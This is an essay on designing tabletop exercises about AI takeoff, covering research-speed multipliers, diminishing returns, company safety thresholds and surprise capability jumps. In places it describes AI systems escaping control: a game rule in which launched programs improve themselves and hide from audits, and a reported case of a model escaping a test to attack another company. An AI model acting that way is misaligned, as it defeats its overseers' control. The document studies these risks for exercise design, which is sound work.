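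| Passage | Years without AI help | Multiplier at start and end | Months if the multiplier stays at its starting value | Months if it rises smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 and 25 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 and 250 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 and 2,000 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

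The last column assumes that, within a passage, each year's worth of progress raises the multiplier by the same percentage. It adds up to about ten months, close to the supplement's overall median of a year, while the column before it adds up to almost two years. A facilitator who changes the multiplier only when a team reaches a milestone therefore more than doubles the length of the takeoff, using the same published numbers.

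To turn the table into a rule, the facilitator keeps a running total of research-years for each team and each turn adds the turn's length times the team's multiplier. A team that starts at the superhuman coder with a multiplier of 5 gains 1.25 research-years in its first three-month turn. If the facilitator recalculates the multiplier after every turn, the next four turns add about 2, 5, 10 and 35 research-years. The team needs a total of 118 and reaches superintelligence during the sixth turn, after about 17 months. Recalculating the multiplier monthly would bring this closer to ten months, just as smaller steps did with the growth law.

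The scenario's figures differ slightly from the supplement's. AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027 and 4 times as fast in March, when the supplement would give 5. By August the American company has a multiplier of 25 and China has 10. In September the company runs 300,000 copies of the AI at about 50 times human speed, but its multiplier reaches only about 50 because it lacks the computing power for all their experiments. According to the scenario, about half of past AI progress came from bigger computers, so making software progress four times as fast only roughly doubles the overall pace. A designer who applies the multiplier to all AI progress will get a takeoff that is too fast.

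AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that its tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of its scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. A facilitator who follows the published multipliers would therefore start with a value of 4 or 5. The organisers chose this moment because they considered it the last point in the scenario that came anywhere near a robust prediction. It suits a game about government decisions, since governments will probably have started paying attention to AI by then. But players skip the period when AI helps research only a little, so they cannot learn whether anyone would have acted on the early signs.

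### How solid the multipliers are

The figure of 5 comes from a list of ways a company could use coders a hundred times faster. It could concentrate its computing power on the most urgent project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2) and design more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5). The list also includes a possible small loss, because the coders would all be copies of one system and share its blind spots. Together the factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

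The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters judged this too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which rests partly on a survey of eight people. A key step in one method is estimating how fast research would go with a tenth of the computing power. The forecasters started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60% of the normal speed, and lowered this to 40% because leading companies' research needs more computing power. Multiplying plausible factors can easily produce an implausible result, so a designer who builds a multiplier this way should check it against a direct estimate, as the forecasters did.

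The uncertainty is greatest for the final transition, where the 80% range for the work people would need to do runs from 2.4 to a million years. The 95 in the table is there so the game can continue, and it does not reflect knowledge about superintelligence.

The forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. After METR's assessment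 of Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues estimated by November that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Their figure of 1.7 describes the overall pace of progress, so it shouldn't be used as the software multiplier in the research-year rule. By the scenario's rough conversion, a software multiplier of 4 doubles the overall pace, so 1.7 corresponds to a software multiplier of about 3.4, which the scenario reaches in early 2027. Entering 1.7 in the rule would start the game at half the correct speed.

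The August update also contains a shortcut that a designer could copy. Coding uplift is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and the shortcut assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift starts at 2 and the part above 1 doubles every five months, giving 3, 5, 9 and 17 at five-month intervals. Uplift reaches 20, his estimate for full automation of coding, after about 21 months. The shortcut suits a scripted scenario, but it isn't a feedback loop, because uplift would keep rising even if every company in the game stopped doing research. A designer can fix this by tying each doubling to a set gain in capability instead of to the calendar.

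### Diminishing returns

None of these rules will behave sensibly for long without something to slow it down. Economists usually represent the growing difficulty of finding ideas with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work in the 1990s:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and k sets the overall pace. The exponents λ and β are the same ones that determined r in the growth law. Writing the rule this way separates L, which players can control, from what they can't. With λ at 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 62% faster. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A reduces its percentage growth rate by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same. If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles L, and the combined effect raises the growth rate by 15%.

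Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, states the same test in a form researchers can check against history: how many times does software double when the number of researchers doubles? If the answer is one, automated research keeps progress exponential, and if it is more than one, progress speeds up. Under steady growth, the answer equals λ divided by β, or 1.4 in the example above. Deciding what counts as a doubling of software is hard. Davidson defines it as being able to run twice as many copies of an AI on the same computers, but better software also makes each copy smarter, and converting that improvement into extra copies takes some speculation.

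Few players will want to use exponents during a game, but the designer can get the same behaviour from a list of how much research each level requires. Suppose each level on the track requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the first level takes a year. If each level doubles research speed, the first four levels take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and all the levels together take less than four years, however many there are. If each level multiplies speed by 1.5, every level takes a year. If each level increases speed by only 20%, the first four take 12, 15, 19 and 23 months. The takeoff accelerates whenever speed grows by a larger factor per level than the research required. Players can understand this rule in a minute and use the list to check whether it holds.

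Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar reasoning to get their 19 years. They assumed that people had put in a total of 10 years of research by the time AI matched a typical researcher at a leading company, and that 5 more would produce the superhuman AI researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next step is twice as large on their scale, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes almost 19 years. If the earlier step had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years, about three times as long.

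Researchers disagree about whether this brake will hold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes one camp that expects better AI to keep finding better algorithms, and another that expects harder ideas or limited computing power to block the loop. METR's work at Anthropic gives the first camp some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far that would prevent further acceleration. The "so far" matters because a doubled pace is little evidence of what would happen at twenty times the pace.

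A game can represent the disagreement without settling it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a model with three main inputs: how much AI speeds up progress at first (2 to 32 times), whether progress then accelerates (60% likely), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion). With computing power held constant, the model gives about a 60% chance of at least three years' progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Before the game, a facilitator could secretly roll a ten-sided die and, on a roll of 1 to 6, let research speed grow faster than the amount of research each new level requires. The players would have to work out from the results whether progress was accelerating, much as real governments would.

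### Work that AI cannot speed up

Diminishing returns concern how hard ideas are to find. Progress is also limited by tasks that take just as long however good the AI is. If AI makes 90% of the work in a project 100 times faster and doesn't speed up the other 10%, the project takes 10.9% of its original time, so it is about nine times faster. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would be only ten times faster.

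| Share of the work AI can do | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the table, once AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, further speed hardly matters, but raising that share from 90% to 99% makes research more than five times faster than it was at 90%. Research can therefore surge late, when AI takes over the tasks that had been holding it back. A designer who permanently caps AI's share of the work rules out such a surge.

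The formula assumes that people keep organising their work in the same way. Under that assumption, making coding 100 times faster would make research five times faster only if coding took up 81% of research time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a fivefold research speedup by assuming that companies reorganise to take advantage of faster coding, for example by running smaller experiments and checking each one more carefully. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates the speedup, at least for companies that have had time to adapt, which they may not have had in a game with short turns.

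Training, which is part of the generation time, also causes delay. The forecasters left this out of their model until August 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also worried about delays that nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. A facilitator could copy this by rolling a four-sided die. On a 1, the transition takes at least two quarterly turns, even if the spreadsheet gives a shorter time.

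### A rehearsal at METR

In early 2026, METR used a tabletop exercise to find out where its own bottlenecks would be. Kwa (2026), who acted as game master, describes how three staff members, a manager and two researchers, played themselves with their real priorities. They pretended to have AI with a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 200 hours. METR expected such systems in 12 to 18 months. Everyone else still had the AI of February 2026, which managed tasks of about 12 hours. The game covered two working days in four half-day turns, each played in 15 minutes. The players recorded their own actions and their AI agents' actions hour by hour in a shared spreadsheet, and consulted the game master for rulings.

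Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the AI of February 2026. The imaginary AI could do tasks 17 times as long, so Kwa calculated that if the gain was threefold, speed would be proportional to task length raised to the power of 0.39. Under this formula, AI that can do tasks ten times as long makes people about 2.5 times as fast.

He warned against putting much weight on the number. The players may have been too optimistic about how much they would finish, and other teams would get different results. The exponent also uses the lowest estimate. A fivefold gain gives an exponent of 0.57, at which tenfold longer tasks make people 3.7 times as fast. The players were also evaluating AI systems rather than building them, and the comparison is with people who already had good AI. A designer can use the exponent to estimate how a multiplier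 might grow from its present value, but not to find that value.

Even a weak effect of AI on research speed, such as an exponent of 0.39, can produce explosive growth if a designer feeds it directly back into the trend. Suppose task length doubles every four months at the present speed of research, and research speeds up with task length to the power of 0.39. The growth law then has an r of 1.39, and task length becomes infinite after about 15 months. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns and assumes AI can speed up the whole trend, including the part that comes from building more data centres.

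The exercise is more convincing about what takes up research time. Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players thought of them, so the players spent their time understanding and checking results, and setting priorities became harder. Afterwards, Kwa sketched a future research project lasting about 42 days, in which agents worked for only about eight hours, so infinitely fast agents would shorten it by less than 1%. The project included ten days waiting for a company to provide access to an unreleased model and 14 days for the company to review the findings.

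He expected people to keep working during those 42 days, probably by running several projects in parallel, and companies under competitive pressure to shorten their reviews. People could also start long experiments before knowing whether they needed them. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could predict reviewers' comments or survey results, so that researchers could improve their work before sending it out. Running projects in parallel increases how much a company discovers per month without making any single project faster. A designer might therefore let the multiplier raise the number of projects a team completes while keeping a minimum number of turns for each one. A government that orders an urgent safety study would then still have to wait for it, even if research as a whole is moving ten times as fast.

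### Using both brakes together

The combined effect of the two brakes is hard to guess. The table uses the earlier list of research requirements, in which each level requires 1.5 times as much research as the last and doubles the speed of the work AI can do. The bottleneck is the tenth of the work that AI cannot speed up. Each entry is the number of months a team needs to reach that level from the one below.

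| Level | No brakes | Rising prices only | Bottleneck only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 15.6 |

With either brake alone, each level comes faster than the one before. With both, progress speeds up slightly until the fourth level and then slows down, because the research required for each level keeps rising after research speed has nearly reached its limit of ten times the original. Players who extrapolated from the first four levels would wrongly expect an explosion.

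The result depends heavily on the tenth of the work that AI can't speed up. If that share is 1% instead, each level takes less time than the one before through the seventh, which takes three and a half months, and the slowdown begins at the eighth. In a game that ends at level seven, this share determines whether the players see an intelligence explosion or a brief acceleration that fades.

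## Setting thresholds that change the pace

If research speeds up gradually, players may never notice a moment that calls for a decision. A threshold creates such a moment by changing the rule for research progress once a team reaches a set capability level. For example, a team might climb one level per turn until it reaches level 4, where its AI can do most research unaided, and three levels per turn after that.

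Even this simple rule can widen a lead. If one team reaches level 4 a turn before its rival, the next turn takes the leader to level 7 and the rival to level 4, so a gap of one level becomes three. The gap then stays at three because both teams are past the threshold. A single threshold therefore enlarges a lead only once, unlike an explosive growth law, which keeps enlarging it. A designer who wants a runaway winner needs several thresholds, each with a higher speed than the last.

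Crossing a threshold can have effects other than faster research, such as a team losing control of its AI or the game ending. The designer also has to decide whether the threshold applies to one team's AI or to all teams' AIs combined, whether players can see it, whether crossing it is always harmful or only risky, and whether anyone can reverse the damage. Two existing games use nearly opposite rules.

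### Accidental launch in the AI Launch Game

In the AI Launch Game, launching a program means letting it improve itself endlessly without human intervention. Players can do this on purpose, but a powerful program may also launch itself. At the start of each turn, every player rolls a six-sided die and adds 1. If the total is smaller than the exponent of their program's power in scientific notation, the program launches. A power of 9,730, for example, is 9.73 × 10³, so its exponent is 3. After launching, the program works only on increasing its own power, and the player has to help it hide.

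The table follows a player who spends every turn on power, using the series from the previous section.

| Turn | Power when the player rolls | Exponent | Rolls that cause a launch | Chance of a launch | Chance of still being in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 101 to 986 | 2 | none | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 9,730 | 3 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 947,000 | 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 in 2 | 42% |
| 11 | 8.97 billion | 9 | any | certain | 0 |

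After eight turns with no risk, the player is certain to lose control within the next three. The launch rule itself is fairly gradual. The chance is one in six once power reaches 1,000, and it rises by another sixth with each further tenfold increase. Players experience a sudden jump in risk because squaring the power carries it past several of these steps at once. The same launch rule would feel gradual with a weaker growth rule, so a designer should calculate the risk at the power levels players will actually reach.

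A player who stops raising power at 986 never risks an accidental launch. When the game ends, someone rolls a die and adds 3, and everyone loses if the total is higher than the exponent of the winning program's safety. An exponent of 9 therefore guarantees survival. Reaching it with power at 986 takes eight turns of safety work. If the player first raises power to 9,730, the whole job takes five turns, but four of the player's rolls each carry a one in six chance of a launch. The player saves three turns but has only a 48% chance of surviving all four rolls.

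Stopping protects a player only from their own program, though. The game ends when any program's power passes 10 billion, and a careful player can't see how close the others are because nobody has to announce their power. Players whose programs have secretly launched also keep rolling dice so that nobody notices.

A launch is sometimes reversible. If one company takes over another, it terminates any launched program it acquires. In an optional variant, players can audit an organisation by a two-thirds vote. The audit returns a secretly launched program to human control and reduces its power, but the target and everyone who voted for the audit lose their research for that turn. This is a good rule to borrow because players must give up research to audit a rival while their other rivals keep working.

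Designers who copy the launch roll should adjust it to the length of their turns. If turns are quarterly instead of yearly, a one in six chance per turn becomes a 52% chance per year. To keep the annual risk at one in six, each quarterly roll should have about a 4.5% chance of a launch, which is close to the chance of rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die.

### When players don't know where danger begins

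Under the ordinary rules, players know exactly where they can stop. The game's designer suggests a variant in which an umpire chooses the size of the danger zone and players can't be sure where it starts.

Suppose the umpire secretly picks 1, 2 or 3 at the start of the game, each with equal probability, and adds it to every die roll. Danger begins at a power of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the number. A player who moves from 986 to 9,730 has a one in eighteen chance of a launch on the next roll. If no launch happens, the probability that danger began at 1,000 falls only from 33% to 29%. The quiet turn is weak evidence of safety, but I expect many players to be reassured by it. The facilitator can show them this calculation afterwards.

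Hiding the threshold also makes agreements harder. When everyone knows that 986 is safe, players can agree not to go above it, although they still need a way to catch cheaters. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious player may argue for a limit of 1,000 and an optimist for 100,000, and neither can prove the other wrong. The designer also asks what would happen if safety research could reduce the chance of a launch or reveal where danger begins. Either change would give players a reason to do safety work early, which the ordinary rules don't.

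### A shared counter in Civilization V

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made a very different rule for Civilization V, a computer strategy game in which players lead rival civilisations through history. Their modification, usually called the Superintelligence mod, replaces the game's normal scientific victory. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod should make us fear superintelligent AI* explains that players win by accumulating AI research points, which certain buildings generate. But every research centre on the map also raises a single AI risk counter, and everybody loses if it reaches 800. Players can hold the counter down by building safety laboratories or paying the game's small neutral states to build them.

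Suppose each centre adds one point per turn to the counter and four players have five centres each. The counter fills in 40 turns. If one player closes all five of their centres, it takes 53 turns. That player has given up the race, and the other three have 13 more turns to win it. If those three each build two more centres in response, the counter rises faster than it did at the start. Closing centres slows a danger that all the players share, but only the player who closes them falls behind, so players have a strong reason to bargain over who builds what.

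Players of the two games therefore learn different things about warning. The mod's players can watch the counter, estimate when it will fill and argue about it in public. Players of the AI Launch Game get eight safe turns followed by a private emergency, and a rival's accident may stay secret until the game is over.

In a critique quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, Games by Angelina objected that the mod's disaster "will always happen unless players avert it", with no element of chance. The critic thought this taught players that AI is fundamentally unsafe, and worried that the university's name would add weight to the message. This is a fair complaint about a game that is partly an outreach tool. Shahar Avin, who managed the project and also worked on Intelligence Rising, told MIT Technology Review that the team wanted to test its own understanding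 of the risk and see how players responded. Players' responses can be informative, but the game can't show whether neglecting the risk leads to disaster, because the designers built in that outcome.

Adding chance creates a different problem, because a player who takes a big risk and gets lucky may conclude that caution was unnecessary. In the AI Launch Game, a player who races to a power of 947,000 has a 42% chance of still being in control after that turn's roll. A designer who uses dice should tell players the odds afterwards, so that they don't judge the decision only by its result.

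Whether a threshold applies to each company individually or is shared by all of them should depend on the danger. If one company's most powerful system could escape and cause a catastrophe, adding up everyone's research is misleading, because many weak companies would reach the threshold as quickly as a few strong ones. A shared threshold makes more sense for dangers that accumulate across companies, such as the spread of dangerous know-how.

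### Borrowing the companies' own thresholds

Designers can use the definitions of dangerous research automation that AI companies have published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two ways to reach its threshold. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute in large part to automated research, and that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

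In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold improvement in a normal year. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement, not 18-fold. On a track where each level multiplies capability by the same amount, a team has doubled its pace when it climbs two levels in the time it used to take to climb one. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double the pace. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because the earlier wording allowed either reading.

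A facilitator can apply this definition more precisely than Anthropic can, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, while the facilitator's spreadsheet already lists that number as the team's base pace. By the rough conversion in *AI 2027*, a doubled overall pace corresponds to a software multiplier of 4. A game that starts with that scenario's superhuman coder therefore starts at or just past Anthropic's threshold, so the players can only discuss how to respond to it.

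The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. These rules are easy to adapt to a game, where reaching High stops a company from earning money with its new model and reaching Critical also restricts its research.

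But the Critical threshold requires the speed-up to last several months, so in a fast takeoff it would be met very late. A fivefold overall pace corresponds to a software multiplier of about 10. Under the earlier rule that adds up research-years, a team that starts with a multiplier of 5 begins its next four quarterly turns at about 8, 19, 41 and 141, so it passes 10 during its second turn. OpenAI would confirm the crossing at a multiplier of about 41 if "several months" means one full turn above 10, or about 141 if it means two.

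Other parts of the definitions are too vague for a rulebook. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that OpenAI doesn't define a superhuman research scientist or specify which safeguards would be good enough at Critical. It also says that self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluator in the documentation for GPT-5.5. Vague definitions have also been a problem in cybersecurity. After an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked another company, experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) disagreed about whether it had crossed the Critical line. A designer who borrows these thresholds should write down a test for each one and decide which player can rule that a company has crossed it.

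The consequences of crossing a threshold need the same care. After crossing its own, Anthropic may pause but isn't obliged to. It plans ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them alone, because a pause by one developer could leave the least careful companies setting the pace. It makes some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Players could write similar promises in a game, and would then have to work out how to check that their rivals were keeping them.

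### Does a sharp threshold invent a cliff?

A designer who triples research speed at level 4 assumes a sudden change there. Real progress may include no such jump, and the evidence from Anthropic looks more gradual. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version's figures, so reaching 2 would take only a small increase. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

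On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the documentation for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic has also admitted that it identified a past acceleration only afterwards.

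The usual reply to the objection is that decisions depend on thresholds even when progress is smooth, as they clearly do at OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and required monitoring that added roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI said only later, in *Path to Astra*, that it believed the model met the Critical threshold, so its behaviour had changed abruptly while it was still unsure about the capability. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and any such limit would also need a threshold.

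I think the reply justifies thresholds in the rules for companies and governments, but not in the rule for research speed. A designer can let AI capability rise smoothly in the spreadsheet and attach a pause, a report or an inspection to a particular value. A jump in research speed needs a separate justification, such as AI taking over the last tasks holding research back. Loss of control is easier to justify as a sudden event, since an AI system either escapes or doesn't, but the probability of escape can still rise gradually.

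Companies may not follow their own thresholds mechanically. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company would act as if the model had crossed it. A game in which crossing a threshold automatically triggers the official response leaves out the company's choice.

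The facilitator can give the company an uncertain measurement and let it decide what to announce. METR's estimate of a doubled pace came with a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz. To imitate this, the facilitator secretly rolls a six-sided die and multiplies the company's true pace by 0.65, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.25 or 1.5. A company with a true pace of 1.6 would measure 2 or more a third of the time, and one with a true pace of 2.6 would measure less than 2 a sixth of the time. The facilitator should keep the same roll for several turns, because a flawed measurement method tends to stay flawed and players could otherwise average out the error. Unless the government team has arranged an inspection, it sees only what the company reports.

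## Introducing surprise capability jumps

Players can prepare for a threshold they can see ahead, but an exercise may also need AI to improve suddenly, when nobody is ready. Some sudden gains follow from a game's rules. When a player of the AI Launch Game goes from a power of 986 to 9,730 in one turn, newcomers may be astonished, but anyone could have calculated the figure in advance from the rulebook. Other gains come from outside the players' choices, as when a start-up that nobody is playing publishes a much better training method. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses the wargamers' term "nature" for important developments that no leader ordered, such as a terrorist attack.

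Whether a jump came from a team's decisions or from the facilitator matters most in the discussion after the game. If capability jumped because one team put all its researchers on the problem, that team could have held back or a rival could have bargained with it, and the players can learn from those choices. Players can learn only how well they coped with a jump that came from a card the facilitator drew. They often can't tell which kind of jump happened, so the facilitator should explain it afterwards.

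### Cards, dice and announcements

Event cards are the most familiar method. Hogan and Brennen describe HAIWIRE, an open-source exercise about AI incidents. Participants draw a random incident, then draw and respond to a series of random "injects", which are plot developments the designer wrote beforehand. Cards let the designer word every surprise carefully, but the odds of drawing a particular card change as the deck shrinks. Suppose a deck of ten cards contains one capability jump and the facilitator draws a card every turn. The chance of a jump is 10% on the first turn. If it hasn't appeared after five turns, the chance on the sixth is 20% because only five cards remain. Returning each card and reshuffling keeps the chance at 10%.

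Rolling a ten-sided die every turn gives a constant chance of a capability jump, and players can watch the roll. But the die determines only whether a jump happens, so the facilitator still has to decide who made the discovery and how large it is, usually while everyone waits.

Alternatively, the facilitator can secretly set before play whether and when a jump will happen. For example, a roll of 1 to 6 on a ten-sided die could set the turn on which it happens, with 7 to 10 meaning that it never does. The facilitator can also skip the dice and announce a jump when the game seems to need one. This is the most flexible method, since a well-timed announcement can revive a stalled game, but it also gives the facilitator the most influence over who wins.

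Finally, the jump can happen before the first turn, as part of the opening scenario, so the designer doesn't need to assign it a probability. But players then have no chance to prevent the jump or prepare for it, and the exercise can only explore how they respond.

### The odds over a whole game

If a jump has the same probability p on every turn, the chance of getting through one turn without a jump is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n turns without one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one jump is therefore

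1 − (1 − p)^n

At 10% per turn over six turns, this is about 47%. The table gives the results for other values.

| Chance per turn | At least one jump in 4 turns | At least one in 6 turns | At least one in 10 turns | Two or more in 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 26% | 40% | 3% |
| 10% | 34% | 47% | 65% | 11% |
| 1 in 6 | 52% | 67% | 84% | 26% |
| 25% | 68% | 82% | 94% | 47% |

With a 10% chance of a jump each turn, nearly half of all six-turn games will contain at least one, which may surprise a designer who thinks of 10% as rare. Choosing the chance for the whole game first and then working out the chance per turn is safer. A 25% chance over six turns requires about 4.7% per turn, which is close to the 5% chance of rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die.

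The chance of a jump during a game depends on both the number of rolls and the probability on each roll. In a six-turn game, a single 10% roll per turn gives a 47% chance of at least one jump. If four teams each roll separately every turn, there are 24 rolls and the chance rises to 92%. Timing can also spoil the exercise. With a single 10% roll per turn, the first jump comes in the last two turns in about a quarter of the games that have one, leaving players little time to respond.

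### Why to settle the jump before play

Suppose the American team spies on a Chinese company on turn 2, and the facilitator tells them it is doing nothing unusual. On turn 4, the facilitator decides that the company has made a breakthrough after a year of secret work. The facilitator must now either contradict the earlier report or claim that the spies missed the project, and the American players will reasonably feel cheated.

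If the facilitator had drawn the jump beforehand, the spies could have found a clue on turn 2, such as an unexplained purchase of chips, though the players might have misread it. The facilitator's notes should therefore record not only the date of the jump but also who makes the discovery, what evidence exists on each earlier turn, who could find it, and what would stop or delay the work. If players close the company's laboratory on turn 3, for instance, the notes might move the breakthrough to another company two turns later. Players can still influence a jump they did not cause, once they have some way of learning about it.

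The facilitator can roll all six dice before the players arrive and write down the results. This keeps the chance of a jump at 47% and removes the facilitator's temptation to bring the jump forward because a cautious team is winning. However, the jump may fall on a turn when everyone is busy with a war over Taiwan. Allowing the facilitator to postpone it by one turn would resolve most such clashes.

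### Measuring a jump in months

A card that says only "a major breakthrough" gives the facilitator no number to enter in the spreadsheet. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the research group AI Impacts, offers a better measure: the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that actually passed. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain is worth 100 years of progress and the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps a catch-up after a long pause from counting as a jump.

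For AI, months are a more useful unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, up from the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress. AI Impacts would also subtract the time since the previous record, so if that record had stood for two months, the jump would shrink to about two months.

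This jump is small, and the measurement is uncertain. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% intervals for the leading models of mid-2026 are about six points wide. If the two newer scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the five-point gain could represent anywhere from under a month to about eight months of progress at the trend rate. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June. By the time Anthropic released its successor on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the record had gained ten months' worth of progress in five months, which looks more like a faster trend than a single jump.

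The first reasoning models were a clearer example of a jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. The best earlier model in the table, released that June, scored 130. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the gain equalled about 13 months of progress. Three of those months had already passed between the two releases, which leaves a jump of about ten months. The top score then rose more than twice as fast as before. A designer should therefore specify whether progress returns to its old pace after a jump or continues at a faster one. A faster pace may soon matter more than the jump itself.

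However, measuring a jump in months can be misleading once research accelerates. Under the rule that adds up research-years, a six-month jump is worth 2.5 research-years to a team with a multiplier of 5 but 12.5 to a team with a multiplier of 25, so the same card becomes five times as powerful later in the game. A designer who has a particular discovery in mind should give it a fixed value in research-years.

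### What history can and can't say about frequency

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to explosives. It found 63 events that produced 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 jumps of at least a century. Many of the jumps came from sparse or irregular data, where almost any new point might look surprising. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if they judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Only ten events produced a robust jump of at least a century.

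The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The study still doesn't give designers a single probability to use in a game. Robust jumps of a century or more occurred about 0.001 times per trend per year, which gives a chance of about 0.15% in a game of six quarterly turns. They also made up 1.4% of new data points. If each turn counts as one new data point, the chance is 8%, more than fifty times higher. The right figure depends on whether breakthroughs come with the passage of time or with each new attempt, and AI companies now make attempts very often.

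A more basic problem is that AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. Neither the ten-month jump in 2024 nor a two-year jump that upended an AI race would have qualified. The study therefore supports making enormous jumps rare, but it provides almost no evidence about the smaller ones that most exercises need.

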